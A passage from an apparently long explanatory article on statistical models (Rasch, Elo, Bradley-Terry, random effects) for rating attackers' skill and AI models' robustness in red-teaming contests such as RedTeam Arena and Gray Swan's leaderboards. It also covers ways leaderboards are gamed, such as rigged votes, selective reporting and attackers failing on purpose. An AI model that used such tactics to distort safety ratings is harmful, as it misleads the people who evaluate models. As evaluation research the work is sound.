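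Researchers have argued about such additions for decades. In the handbook chapter *Rasch Model*, von Davier reports that supporters value the model's few simple assumptions, while critics find them too restrictive. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* objects that it is unclear where to stop adding terms: if questions have a discrimination, people could have a sensitivity too. This matters for attack data because the attacker with one strong and one weak prompt has a shallow slope on every target, and a model with slopes only for targets would wrongly attribute that slope to the targets.

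The plain formula also lets the chance of success get as close to 0% or 100% as it likes. A floor f and a ceiling c limit it:

p = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−(s − r)))

Judging errors give the recorded success rate a floor and a ceiling. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes and recognises only 90% of real successes, the recorded rate can't fall below 2% or rise above 90%, however robust the target or skilled the attacker. A ceiling could also come from a filter that blocks some share of attempts regardless of skill.

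Floors strongly affect estimates for robust targets. If an attacker has skill 0 and two targets have robustness 4 and 6, the true success rates are 1.8% and 0.25%, a gap of 2 in log-odds. With a 2% floor, the recorded rates are 3.8% and 2.2%, and the gap shrinks to about 0.5. An analyst whose model left out the floor would miss about three quarters of the difference.

raschmeas.info's *The Rasch Paradigm* questions the value of estimating floors at all, since a floor describes people of infinitely low ability, about whom nobody has data. This is a reasonable objection in an exam, but a weaker one in red teaming, where most success rates are within a few points of zero. The real difficulty is telling a floor from a small amount of genuine success, because both look like a handful of recorded breaks. Having people re-check those breaks will usually settle it better than fitting another term.

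### Scoring examinees, questions and judges together

Educational testers faced a similar problem when human judges marked the exams. A low mark could mean a weak candidate, a hard question or a severe judge. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, compare the situation to a diving competition, where the aim is to find the best diver regardless of which dives they performed and which judges they got. Their many-facet Rasch model gives each party its own number:

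ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the chance of receiving mark k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of receiving the mark just below it. B is the examinee's ability, D the question's difficulty, C the judge's severity, and F_k the height of the step up to mark k. When the only marks are fail and pass, the step term drops out and the left side is the ordinary log-odds. An attack record then fits the model as follows:

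log-odds of a recorded success = attacker's skill − target's robustness − goal's difficulty − judge's severity

Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue samples for microscopes. Fifteen judges marked 287 examinees on 15 tasks, scoring each task from 0 to 3. Every examinee had three judges, who marked five tasks each. The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51. One examinee with a raw score of 25 had an estimated ability of 0.43, while another with a raw score of 33 had one of 0.41. The two were practically equal in ability, but with a pass mark of 30, the first would have failed and the second would have passed because of the judges they happened to get.

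Training the judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores*, 18 judges of a similar exam agreed on criteria during a three-hour training session, but their severities still ranged from −1.19 to 1.08. Two examinees with the same raw score of 64 had estimated abilities of 1.67 and 0.85.

These exams used human judges who rotated between tasks. Linacre and colleagues warn that if each task has its own judge, nobody can tell a hard task from a severe judge. The same would be true of two targets that each had their own judge.

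A severity term also can't represent every judging error. Severity multiplies the odds of success by a constant, so a lenient judge who turns a 1% success rate into about 3% would turn 0.1% into about 0.3%. A judge who wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes adds about two percentage points to both rates, and modelling that error requires a floor on the success probability.

### The model's assumptions

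The plain formula treats skill and robustness as one-dimensional, so that a single number captures everything relevant about an attacker or a target. Rasch himself described ability as relative to a particular kind of question. An attacker might be excellent at getting chatbots to produce forbidden text but poor at hijacking agents, and no single skill value would describe both. Stanford AIMS Lab shows how to add a dimension, in a model that separates a target's ordinary ability θ₁ from its adversarial robustness θ₂:

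log-odds of a correct response = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

The weights a₁ and a₂ describe how much success on a question depends on each trait, and b is the question's difficulty. The same approach could give each target a separate robustness to each type of attack. Otherwise, the target's single robustness value depends on the mix of attack types that the attackers used.

The formula also rules out interactions between particular attackers and particular targets. If B is one unit more robust than A, it must be one unit more robust against every attacker. Pooling results can hide such interactions, as in a small taste test that Bradley describes. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each diet appeared in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge preferred the first diet once, and the second judge preferred it seven times. Despite this sharp disagreement, the three diets looked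 roughly equal when the judges were combined, with 8, 12 and 10 preferences. In the same way, two targets could have equal estimated robustness even if one is weak against half of the attackers and the other is weak against the other half.

Attempts must be independent once skill and robustness are taken into account, meaning that the result of one attempt shouldn't change the chance of success on another. An attacker's results can still look related, since a skilled attacker will tend to succeed on many targets. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, extends the condition to other people's answers, which in a contest would rule out sharing successful attacks. Repeating a prompt can also break independence. Ten independent attempts with a 27% chance each will succeed at least once 96% of the time, but if all ten use the same prompt and the target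 always responds to it in the same way, the chance stays at 27%.

Finally, skill and robustness have to stay constant during data collection. Rasch left learning and adaptation to a different, dynamic kind of model. In red teaming, attackers learn from almost every reply, and developers may patch a target halfway through, as the Nova teams did between tournaments. If an attacker starts at skill −1 and finishes at +1, a single estimate will fall in between, and the targets they attacked last will look weaker than they are. An analyst can estimate a separate skill for each week, which leaves less data for each estimate, or use Elo ratings, which change after every contest and never reach a final value.

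## Elo ratings and the RedTeam Arena leaderboard

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess, where results arrive one game at a time and players improve. It predicts wins with the same formula, but it adjusts two ratings after each contest instead of fitting all the results at once. For an attack, the steps are:

1. Calculate the chance of success from the current ratings, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − r))).
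2. Record the outcome o as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
3. Add η(o − p) to the attacker's skill and subtract the same amount from the target's robustness. The organiser chooses the step size η.

Suppose a player with skill 1 attacks a target with robustness 0, so that p is 73%, and the attack fails. With a step size of 0.1, the player's skill drops by 0.073 and the target's robustness rises by 0.073. The predicted chance of success for the same pair falls to 70%. A success would have moved each rating by only 0.027, because success was the more likely outcome. If the ratings are right, these movements cancel out on average, since 73% of 0.027 equals 27% of 0.073.

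Rating updates become very uneven when success is rare. At a predicted success chance of 1%, a failure moves the ratings by 0.001 and a success moves them by 0.099, so it takes 99 failures to undo one success. A robust target's Elo rating also rises slowly. If 200 newcomers with skill 0 each attack a new target once and all fail, its robustness rises from 0 to about 2.9. The next newcomer's predicted chance of success is then still 5%, well above the upper limit of roughly 1.5% implied by 200 straight failures.

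*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that the Elo update is a form of online gradient descent, where each step moves the ratings in the direction that would have reduced the latest prediction error. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, Elo's average error is guaranteed to eventually get close to that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight. This guarantee holds even if skills change or the formula is wrong, but it is only useful if some set of fixed ratings predicts the results reasonably well.

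### Converting to chess points

In chess ratings, a player who is d points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and the player in the example loses about 13 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a different conversion. They multiply their coefficients by 400 and add 1,000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings. This gives true chess points only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms, but their formula uses natural logarithms. A 400-point lead would then be one unit of log-odds, which means a 73% chance of winning instead of 91%. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, use the base-10 formula in their simulations, so the mismatch may exist only in the post. The choice of unit doesn't affect the model's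 predictions, but readers need to know the unit to convert a published gap back into a success rate.

### How RedTeam Arena rated players, models and words

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, launched RedTeam Arena in September 2024 together with a jailbreaker known as Pliny and the BASI community. Players of its first game, Bad Words, try to get a model to say a particular forbidden word. In LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, the launch post, each round is a contest between a player on one side and a model and a word on the other:

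chance that the player wins = e^player / (e^player + e^(model + word))

The log-odds are therefore the player's rating minus the model's rating minus the word's rating, which is the skill-minus-robustness formula with a term for the goal's difficulty. LMSYS called this "Extended Elo". After each round, all three ratings move by η(o − p), the player's in the opposite direction from the other two.

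Suppose the player has a rating of 1, the model 0.6 and the word −0.6. The player again has a 73% chance of winning, but loses. The player's rating drops to 0.927, the model's rises to 0.673 and the word's rises to −0.527, so the player's chance of winning a rematch with the same model and word falls to 69%. The model's and word's ratings rise by the same amount because one round isn't enough to tell which of them stopped the player. Their effects can be separated only as the word is played with other models and the model with other words.

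Ordinary Elo could treat every combination of a model and a word as a separate opponent. With 10 models and 100 words, this would require 1,000 ratings, whereas Extended Elo needs 110, one for each model and each word. Both methods also need one rating per player. If players complete 10,000 rounds, spread evenly, each combination appears in only 10 rounds, but each model appears in 1,000 and each word in 100. The difference in the number of ratings grows with the size of the game. With 20 models and 200 words, Extended Elo needs 220 ratings instead of 4,000.

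LMSYS says the model and the word are sampled for each round, which removes the main source of confounding if players had no say in either. Players could still quit, however, and the published rule oddly counts quitting as a successful attack, since the outcome is 1 if the player "won (or forfeited)".

Taken literally, this rule rewards forfeiting. A player with a rating of 0 who faces a combined strength of 2 has a 12% chance of winning. With a step size of 0.1, playing on and failing lowers the player's rating by 0.012, while forfeiting raises it by 0.088. The model and the word each lose 0.088 when the player forfeits, so forfeits would do the most damage to the ratings of the models that players find most hopeless to attack. The rule also appears in LMArena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, a copy of the post hosted by the company that now runs Chatbot Arena.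 The description may be wrong, and the scoring code may treat forfeits differently.

Outsiders would need the game's records to check how much this mattered. LMSYS planned to publish them after a short delay for responsible disclosure, but LMArena's copy still describes publication as a plan, and there seems to be no public dataset or later analysis of the ratings. Even with the data, the model ratings wouldn't be a safety ranking, because LMSYS considers easily persuaded models more controllable rather than worse, and saying a rude word is a very narrow kind of misbehaviour.

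### Updating ratings or fitting them all at once

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a batch version, Extended Bradley-Terry, which uses the same additive formula but fits all the results at once. If strengths are fixed and the formula is right, its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. The online version can track changing strengths, but its estimates never converge.

The step size controls this trade-off. If the opponents' ratings are correct, a rating fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of about √(η/2). After a small change in true strength, it takes about 1 / (ηp(1 − p)) attempts to make up 63% of the difference. These approximations give:

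| Step size | Typical fluctuation | Attempts to adapt at a 50% success rate | Attempts to adapt at a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 (39 chess points) | 40 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 (12 chess points) | 400 | about 10,000 |

A robust target's online rating can therefore be both noisy and out of date. A batch fit avoids the fluctuation, but if nobody has broken a target, its best-fitting robustness is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the estimate finite. The estimate then depends partly on how strong a penalty the analyst chose.

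Chatbot Arena began with online Elo and moved to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, the update announcing the change, explains that the Elo ratings had varied considerably. The organisers had steadied them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the results, but this discarded the game order that Elo uses to track change. They had little reason to update game by game, because they had every past vote and most of the models were static. The two methods produced almost the same ranking, but Bradley-Terry gave more accurate confidence intervals.

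LMSYS also separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously combined, because the ratings assume fixed strengths. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not immediately tell whether users preferred the March version or whether the voters and opponents had changed, so it brought the March version back. After 1,000 new votes, the March version was still performing well. Evaluators of attacks face the same problem when a vendor updates a model without changing its name.

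LMSYS's reasons for switching only partly apply to an attack contest. The organisers have all the records and most targets stay the same, but the attackers learn. One compromise would be to update targets' ratings in small steps and attackers' ratings in larger ones. The US Chess Federation similarly uses smaller steps for players who have played more games.

Both methods make systematic errors when their formula is wrong. Tang and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. Elo still predicted results better than more flexible systems on several of them, because the flexible systems need more data than most players provide. In tennis, with about 52 matches per player, Elo's average error was 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a method that estimated every pair separately. (Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.)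 In the card game Hearthstone, where each of 27 types of deck had over 4,600 games, the flexible methods did slightly better.

A rating system can predict results well and still rank players incorrectly. Tang and colleagues prove that if all pairings are equally likely, Elo's long-run ranking is the same as a ranking by average win rate. With arbitrary pairings, Elo can put players in the wrong order even when a clear true order exists and the data are unlimited. A joint rating can therefore improve the ranking only when pairings are uneven, and its adjustment then relies on the formula being at least roughly right. This is a problem for contests in which attackers choose their targets, because they need the adjustment.

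### Private testing

Disputes over Chatbot Arena continued after it adopted Bradley-Terry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million of its contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release. Providers could choose which variant to publish, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high even if all the variants are equally good.

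To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test variants and that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The second point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because picking the best score favors variants that scored high by chance. If 27 identical variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

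How much providers gained in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That seems reasonable for variants of equal quality, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. Variants that differ in quality would produce a larger gain, but part of it would reflect a better model. Fresh votes also reduce the bias. If a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

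Selective reporting is also a problem in attack contests, and low success rates make it worse in relative terms. Suppose a vendor collects 1,000 independent attempts on each of ten identical variants, and each variant loses to 1% of attacks. If the vendor publishes only the lowest success rate, that rate will average about 0.55%. Joint estimation doesn't help, because the unpublished results are not in the data. The organiser can publish every variant's result, as Singh and colleagues recommend, or have attackers test the chosen variant again and count only the new attempts.

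### Uneven sampling and removed models

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

Ratings based on fewer contests are less certain, and the choice of ranking method can make this worse. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes a comparison of four methods in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and Elo depended heavily on its settings. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, was the most consistent. LMArena's current ranking code, introduced in *Arena-Rank*,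 still uses Bradley-Terry but reweights the data to treat models with fewer contests fairly.

Counts are just as uneven in attack contests. In one snapshot of Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku both had a success rate of 2.45% per chat. But o3 had 14,724 chats and Haiku had 93,069, so o3's standard error would be about 2.5 times Haiku's even if all the chats were independent.

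Uneven numbers of attempts do more harm when a ranking uses totals, as in the SaTML contest. Gray Swan's *Harmful AI Assistant Leaderboard* ranks models by fewest breaks, placing o1 second with 1,170 and GPT-4o fifth with 1,933. But GPT-4o had far more chats. The attack success rate was 6.9% against GPT-4o and 7.1% against o1, so GPT-4o would rank second by rate.

Organisers can avoid the problem by arranging the contests themselves. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a competition in which participants submitted automated attackers and defenders, and nearly every attacker met every defender. All of them ran on the same model, yet success rates varied by 23 percentage points across attackers and 26 across defenders. This design is easy to run when attackers are programs, but human attackers have limited time and may not want to spend it on a target that someone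 else picked.

Removing models causes a different kind of unevenness. Chatbot Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing. They also simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Halfway through, they began to shift the mix of tasks, and in one version they also removed a model. Removing it changed the final ranking, because its old results no longer represented the current tasks.

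Attackers' skill often changes during an attack contest. A target removed after the first week has faced only unpractised attackers, so a batch fit that assigns each attacker one fixed skill will make it look more robust than it was. Removing targets can also break the chains of shared opponents that a joint model needs to compare all attackers and targets on one scale.

### Manipulated results

Bradley-Terry fits all strengths together, so a vote on two models can change the estimated strength of a third. Using a copy of about 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes, Min and colleagues found that hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank, even though most of those votes were on other models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) combined dishonest voting with choosing prompts that favour one model and entering copies of other models. On a dataset of 55 models,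 the combination raised a model by up to 45 places.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top model in a set of 57,477 votes by removing 5 votes or reversing 3. They chose those votes for maximum effect, but random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Such a fragile result mostly indicates that the top two models were nearly tied. On average, it took 13 times as many changes to shift a ranking by more than the confidence intervals allow.

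Attackers have less freedom to cheat than voters, because a voter can prefer any answer while an attacker has to convince a judge that the target misbehaved. But attackers can still fail on purpose to make a target look more robust. They can also make a target look less robust by holding back against the others, which lowers their estimated skill and makes their successes against that target reduce its rating more. Gray Swan gave the targets random false names, which makes this harder as long as attackers can't recognise a model from its replies.

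Copies of attackers can also distort the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry ranking in effect rewards a high average win rate against whichever opponents are present. A vendor could therefore raise its model's rating by entering many copies of an automated attacker that does unusually badly against that model. The skill-minus-robustness formula cannot represent such mismatches, but the third Nova tournament showed that they occur, so organisers need to limit near-identical entries or count them as one attacker.

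## When the data can separate skill from robustness

A rating program can output a skill for every attacker and a robustness for every target even when the data don't determine them. This is sometimes harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every value changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is always the analyst's choice, but that choice doesn't affect the differences used to compare targets.

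The problem is serious when the records fall into separate groups. Suppose team 1 attacks only A, team 2 attacks only B, and each succeeds half of the time. The teams could be equally skilled and the targets equally robust, but team 2 could also be three units more skilled and B three units more robust, since the difference between skill and robustness would still be 0 in each pairing. A million more attempts with the same pairings would make both success rates more precise but wouldn't show which target is more robust.

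### Links between attackers and targets

If team 1 also attacks B, the change in its success rate gives the gap between the targets. The link can also be indirect: if team 1 attacks A and C, and team 2 attacks C and B, the gap from A to B is the gap from A to C in team 1's results plus the gap from C to B in team 2's. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats such data as a graph, with a line between each person and each question they tried. If the graph is in several pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

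Random assignment can link attackers and targets with few pairings. Peng and colleagues prove that when people try questions at random, the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of people and questions grow, even if each person tries only a small share of the questions. With 65 attackers and 44 targets, as in the SaTML contest, a random 15% of the possible pairings would connect all the attackers and targets about 95% of the time. The SaTML teams tried 41% of the pairings, but they chose their targets themselves.

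A model that also subtracts a difficulty for each goal has two free constants, because the analyst can add 1 to every skill and every robustness, or to every skill and every difficulty, without changing the predictions. A severity term for judges adds a third. If the model has slopes, doubling every skill and robustness while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst then has to fix the unit of the scale as well as its zero, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) do in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

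Differences in goals can also prevent a comparison between targets that share attackers. Suppose both teams attack both targets, but every attempt on A pursues one goal and every attempt on B pursues another. If the teams succeed less often on B, B could be more robust or its goal could be harder. The model has six numbers (two skills, two robustness values and two difficulties), but the data determine only three differences among them. That leaves three free constants instead of two, and one of them affects the comparison between A and B.

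### When one side never loses

Links do not always make the estimates finite. A target that nobody has broken has an infinite best-fitting robustness, even if every attacker has tried it. An attacker who never succeeds gets a skill of minus infinity, and one who never fails gets plus infinity.

A Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates exactly when, however one divides the competitors into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) states this condition, which comes from a 1957 paper by Ford. In attack data, a success is a win for the attacker and a failure is a win for the target. One can check the condition by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each attempt. It holds if one can follow the arrows from any attacker or target to every other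 attacker and target.

The condition can fail even when every attacker and model has both won and lost. Suppose experts sometimes break A and sometimes fail, novices sometimes break B and sometimes fail, and the only link is that experts also attacked B and succeeded every time. Experts and A then form one group, novices and B form another, and no member of the second group has ever beaten a member of the first. Raising the values of the experts and A together leaves the predictions within each group unchanged and makes the experts' perfect record against B more likely, so the estimated gap between A and B is infinite.

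Organisers can plan who attacks whom but not who wins, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that one can only check Ford's condition once all the results are in. In the SaTML contest, every target lost at least once, but Debenedetti and colleagues report that only 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted a secret. The best-fitting skill for each of the other 30 is minus infinity, so their predicted chance of success is zero against every target, and their attempts have no influence on the comparison between targets.

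Wu and colleagues suggest analysing the groups separately when the condition fails. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler uses graph theory to analyse such results even though some estimates are infinite. Butler's approach is the most cautious, but a leaderboard usually needs a finite number for every target.

### Penalties and priors

One way to get finite estimates is to change the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the table of wins and losses so that Ford's condition always holds. A more common way is to use a penalty, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. The penalty adds λ times the size of the coefficients to the quantity that the fit minimises, so a coefficient takes an extreme value only if that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

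A penalty on squared values has the same effect on the best-fitting estimate as a normal prior, an assumption about how robustness varies before seeing any results. A small standard deviation means that the analyst expects most targets to be close to average. Suppose attackers of skill 0 make 200 attempts on a target and all of them fail. If the prior has a mean of 0, the most probable robustness and the success rate it implies are:

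| Standard deviation of the prior | After 200 failures | After 2,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 (2.0%) | 5.8 (0.29%) |
| 2 | 5.1 (0.63%) | 7.0 (0.09%) |
| 3 | 5.7 (0.32%) | 7.8 (0.04%) |

After 200 failures, the first analyst's estimated success rate is six times the third's, and after 2,000 it is almost seven times. More failures lower every estimate, but the analysts still disagree by about the same factor. Only a success would reduce this disagreement. For a target that nobody has broken, it is better to publish the number of attempts and an upper limit on the success rate than a single robustness value.

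A prior also hides missing links. Suppose team 1 breaks A 73% of the time, team 2 breaks B 27% of the time, and neither team attacks the other's target. The log-odds differ by 2, but the records don't show how much of the difference is due to the teams or the targets. If the priors for skill and robustness have the same standard deviation, the model assigns half of the difference to the targets and reports that B is one unit more robust. If skill has twice the standard deviation of robustness, the reported gap is 0.4. More attempts by the same teams on the same targets would not change either number, and the program may not warn that the gap came from the prior.

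Using the same prior for every target at least treats vendors alike. Macrì Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2024) explain in *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* that identical normal priors avoid building in an advantage for any team. Such priors still pull estimates for an outstanding team or target towards the average.

### How precise a comparison is

When one group attacks two targets, the standard error of the gap follows from the number of attempts n and the chance of success p on each target:

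standard error = √[1 / (n_A p_A(1 − p_A)) + 1 / (n_B p_B(1 − p_B))]

With 100 attempts each on A and B, this gives a standard error of 0.30 for the experts and 0.38 for the novices. The novices' attempts are less informative because they rarely break B. The true gap is 1, so data from either group would usually show that B is more robust, but the 95% interval would extend at least 0.6 units on each side of the estimate. Combining the two groups reduces the standard error to 0.24.

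Extra attempts help only if they improve the least precise measurement in the comparison. If the experts make 10,000 attempts on A and 20 on B, while the novices make 10,000 on B alone, the standard error of the gap is about 0.45, worse than the experts achieved with 200 attempts. Nearly all of the error comes from the experts' 20 attempts on B. The novices' attempts measure their own skill relative to B, which doesn't help to compare B with A.

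At low success rates, precision depends more on the number of successes than on the number of attempts, because the standard error of a target's log-odds is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes. If a group makes 1,000 attempts on each of two targets and gets 10 successes on one and 5 on the other, the estimated gap in log-odds is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.55. A twofold difference in success rates could therefore easily be due to chance, even after 2,000 attempts.

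In a large contest, the links form a network. In *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, Jochmans and Weidner (2016) show for linear models that precision depends on how easily removing links would split the network in two. They studied a large network of North Carolina elementary school teachers, connected by the students the teachers had taught. This network was so weakly connected that the usual standard errors were, on average, about 40% too small. A contest in which only a few people link two groups of targets could have the same problem.

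The choice of zero point also affects the published error bars. If an analyst sets A's robustness to 0 and A has few successes, every other target's standard error includes the uncertainty about A, even when those targets each have thousands. Wu and colleagues recommend making the robustness values add up to zero instead, which minimises the sum of their variances. The estimated gap between any two targets, and its standard error, are the same under either choice.

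### Many attackers with few attempts each

Adding attackers doesn't always make the estimates more accurate, because each new attacker's skill is also unknown. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general problem in 1948. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) discusses an example in which someone measures each of many objects twice to estimate the variance of the measurement errors. The objects' true values are unknown, so the best guess for each is the midpoint of its two measurements. Measurements tend to be closer to their own midpoint than to the true value, so the errors look too small. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is about half the true variance, however many objects there are.

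The same thing happens when each attacker tries A and B once. With 500 experts and 500 novices, the expected results are:

| Attackers | Broke only A | Broke only B | Broke both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 183 | 67 | 250 |
| Novices | 118 | 44 | 338 |
| Total | 301 | 111 | 588 |

Joint maximum likelihood estimates every attacker's skill and both robustness values at once. Attackers who broke both models or neither get infinite skill estimates and drop out. The other 412 each have one success in two attempts, so their estimated skill is the value at which their chances of breaking A and B add up to 1. This value is halfway between the two robustness estimates. If the estimated gap is g, each of these attackers has a skill g/2 above A's robustness, and their predicted log-odds of having broken A are g/2. The observed log-odds are ln(301/111), or about 1, so the estimated gap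 is about 2, twice the true gap.

Joint estimation would still give 2 with a million attackers. *On the Relationships Between Sum Score Based Estimation and Joint Maximum Likelihood*, by del Pino, San Martín and colleagues, attributes the bias to the fact that joint estimation gives everyone with the same total score the same ability, which ignores the luck in those scores.

Counting the attackers who broke only one of the two models avoids the problem. 301 broke only A and 111 broke only B, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1, which matches the true gap, with a standard error of 0.11. Statisticians call this conditional maximum likelihood, because it takes each attacker's total as given. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) notes that the method requires no assumption about how the unknown skills are distributed. For longer tests, *Random pairing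 MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) randomly pairs each person's answers and compares the two questions in each pair. It is meant for data in which people answer only a few questions.

The counting method doesn't estimate attackers' skills, and it discards many attackers. If two targets break in 1% and 0.4% of attempts, and each attacker tries each target once, only about 14 in 1,000 attackers will break exactly one target.

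Joint estimation improves quickly with more attempts per person. A common correction for its bias multiplies the estimates by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of questions. Jansen, van den Wollenberg and Wierda, in *Correcting Unconditional Parameter Estimates in the Rasch Model for Inconsistency*, warn that this correction has been proved only for two questions, and that the simulations supporting it for longer tests used symmetrically spread difficulties. Five attempts on each of two targets are equivalent to a symmetric ten-question test, so the estimated gap between the targets would be about 11% too large. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives a more general rule: the bias is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. In the Gray Swan contest with 464 attackers, each person made 585 attempts on average, so the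 bias is probably small. It matters more for a public game that thousands of people try once or twice.

### Treating skills as draws from a distribution

The other standard remedy is a random-effects model, which assumes that skills follow a normal distribution. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes it alongside the conditional method. The analyst estimates how widely skills vary instead of estimating a separate skill for each of 1,000 attackers. For each attacker, the model averages the probability of the observed results over all possible skills, weighted by how common each skill is. The analyst then chooses the robustness values and the spread of skills that make all of the results most likely.

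The model can then estimate each attacker's skill by combining their results with the distribution of skills. If skills have a standard deviation of 1, an attacker whose results suggest a skill of 2 above average, with a standard error of 1, gets an estimate of 1 above average. With a standard error of 0.25, the estimate is 1.9. An attacker who has never succeeded gets a low but finite estimate. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) describes this pull towards the average as a drawback of a method that can use the whole network.

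A hierarchical Bayesian model adds priors for the spread of skills and the other unknowns, and gives a range of plausible values for each. It can also treat goals or tasks as draws from a distribution, so that estimates for tasks with little data also draw on results from the others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used such a model in a trial with 153 novices. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, a ratio of 0.79. After accounting for participants' skill and pooling results across all five tasks, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which includes 1 (no effect). The estimate moved above 1 because of results on other tasks and the assumption that AI access has related effects across tasks, so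 it is weaker evidence than a ratio of 1.32 in the core results would have been.

Van Doren and Ford (2025) applied random effects to red teaming in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They sent the same 726 prompts, written by 26 red teamers, to four models and had 17 annotators rate the replies. In log-odds, the standard deviation was 1.92 for prompt strength and 0.66 for annotators' tendency to record harm. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplied a prompt's odds of success by about seven and an annotator's odds of recording harm by about two.

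Every model received every prompt, so differences between red teamers can't confound the comparison. However, the analysis has no random effect for red teamers, so it treats two prompts by the same person as unrelated. Its error bars are therefore probably too narrow for predicting what a different group of 26 people would find.

A random-effects estimate can also differ from the raw rate. Attack prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, but the random-effects model estimated a success rate of 2.8%. The lower figure is for a typical prompt and annotator, whereas the raw rate averages over all of them, including strong prompts that succeed far more often. Averaging the model's predictions over the distributions of prompts and annotators gives about 9%, which removes most of the discrepancy.

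Random effects can give badly wrong estimates when skilled attackers prefer certain targets. Suppose experts attack only B and break it 50% of the time, while novices attack only A and break it 27% of the time. Everyone who attacks the same target does about equally well, so a model that draws all attackers' skills from one distribution estimates that skill hardly varies. It therefore attributes the difference in success rates to the targets and estimates that A is one unit more robust than B, when the reverse is true. If each attacker's skill were a separate, unconstrained parameter, the fit would have no unique answer, which is more useful than a precise but wrong one.

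### Workers who change firms

Economists have a similar problem with wages. A firm's wages may be high because it pays generously or because it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. In 1999, John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a model that separates the two. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) review it in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*. Leaving out known factors such as experience, the model is:

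log wage = worker effect + firm effect + noise

Workers correspond to attackers and firms to targets, with log wages in place of log-odds. A high-paying firm is like a target with low robustness. Only workers who change jobs provide evidence about differences between firms, because the wages of a worker who stays at one firm don't show what another firm would have paid them. Similarly, an attacker who tries only one target adds nothing to the comparison between targets, even after thousands of attempts.

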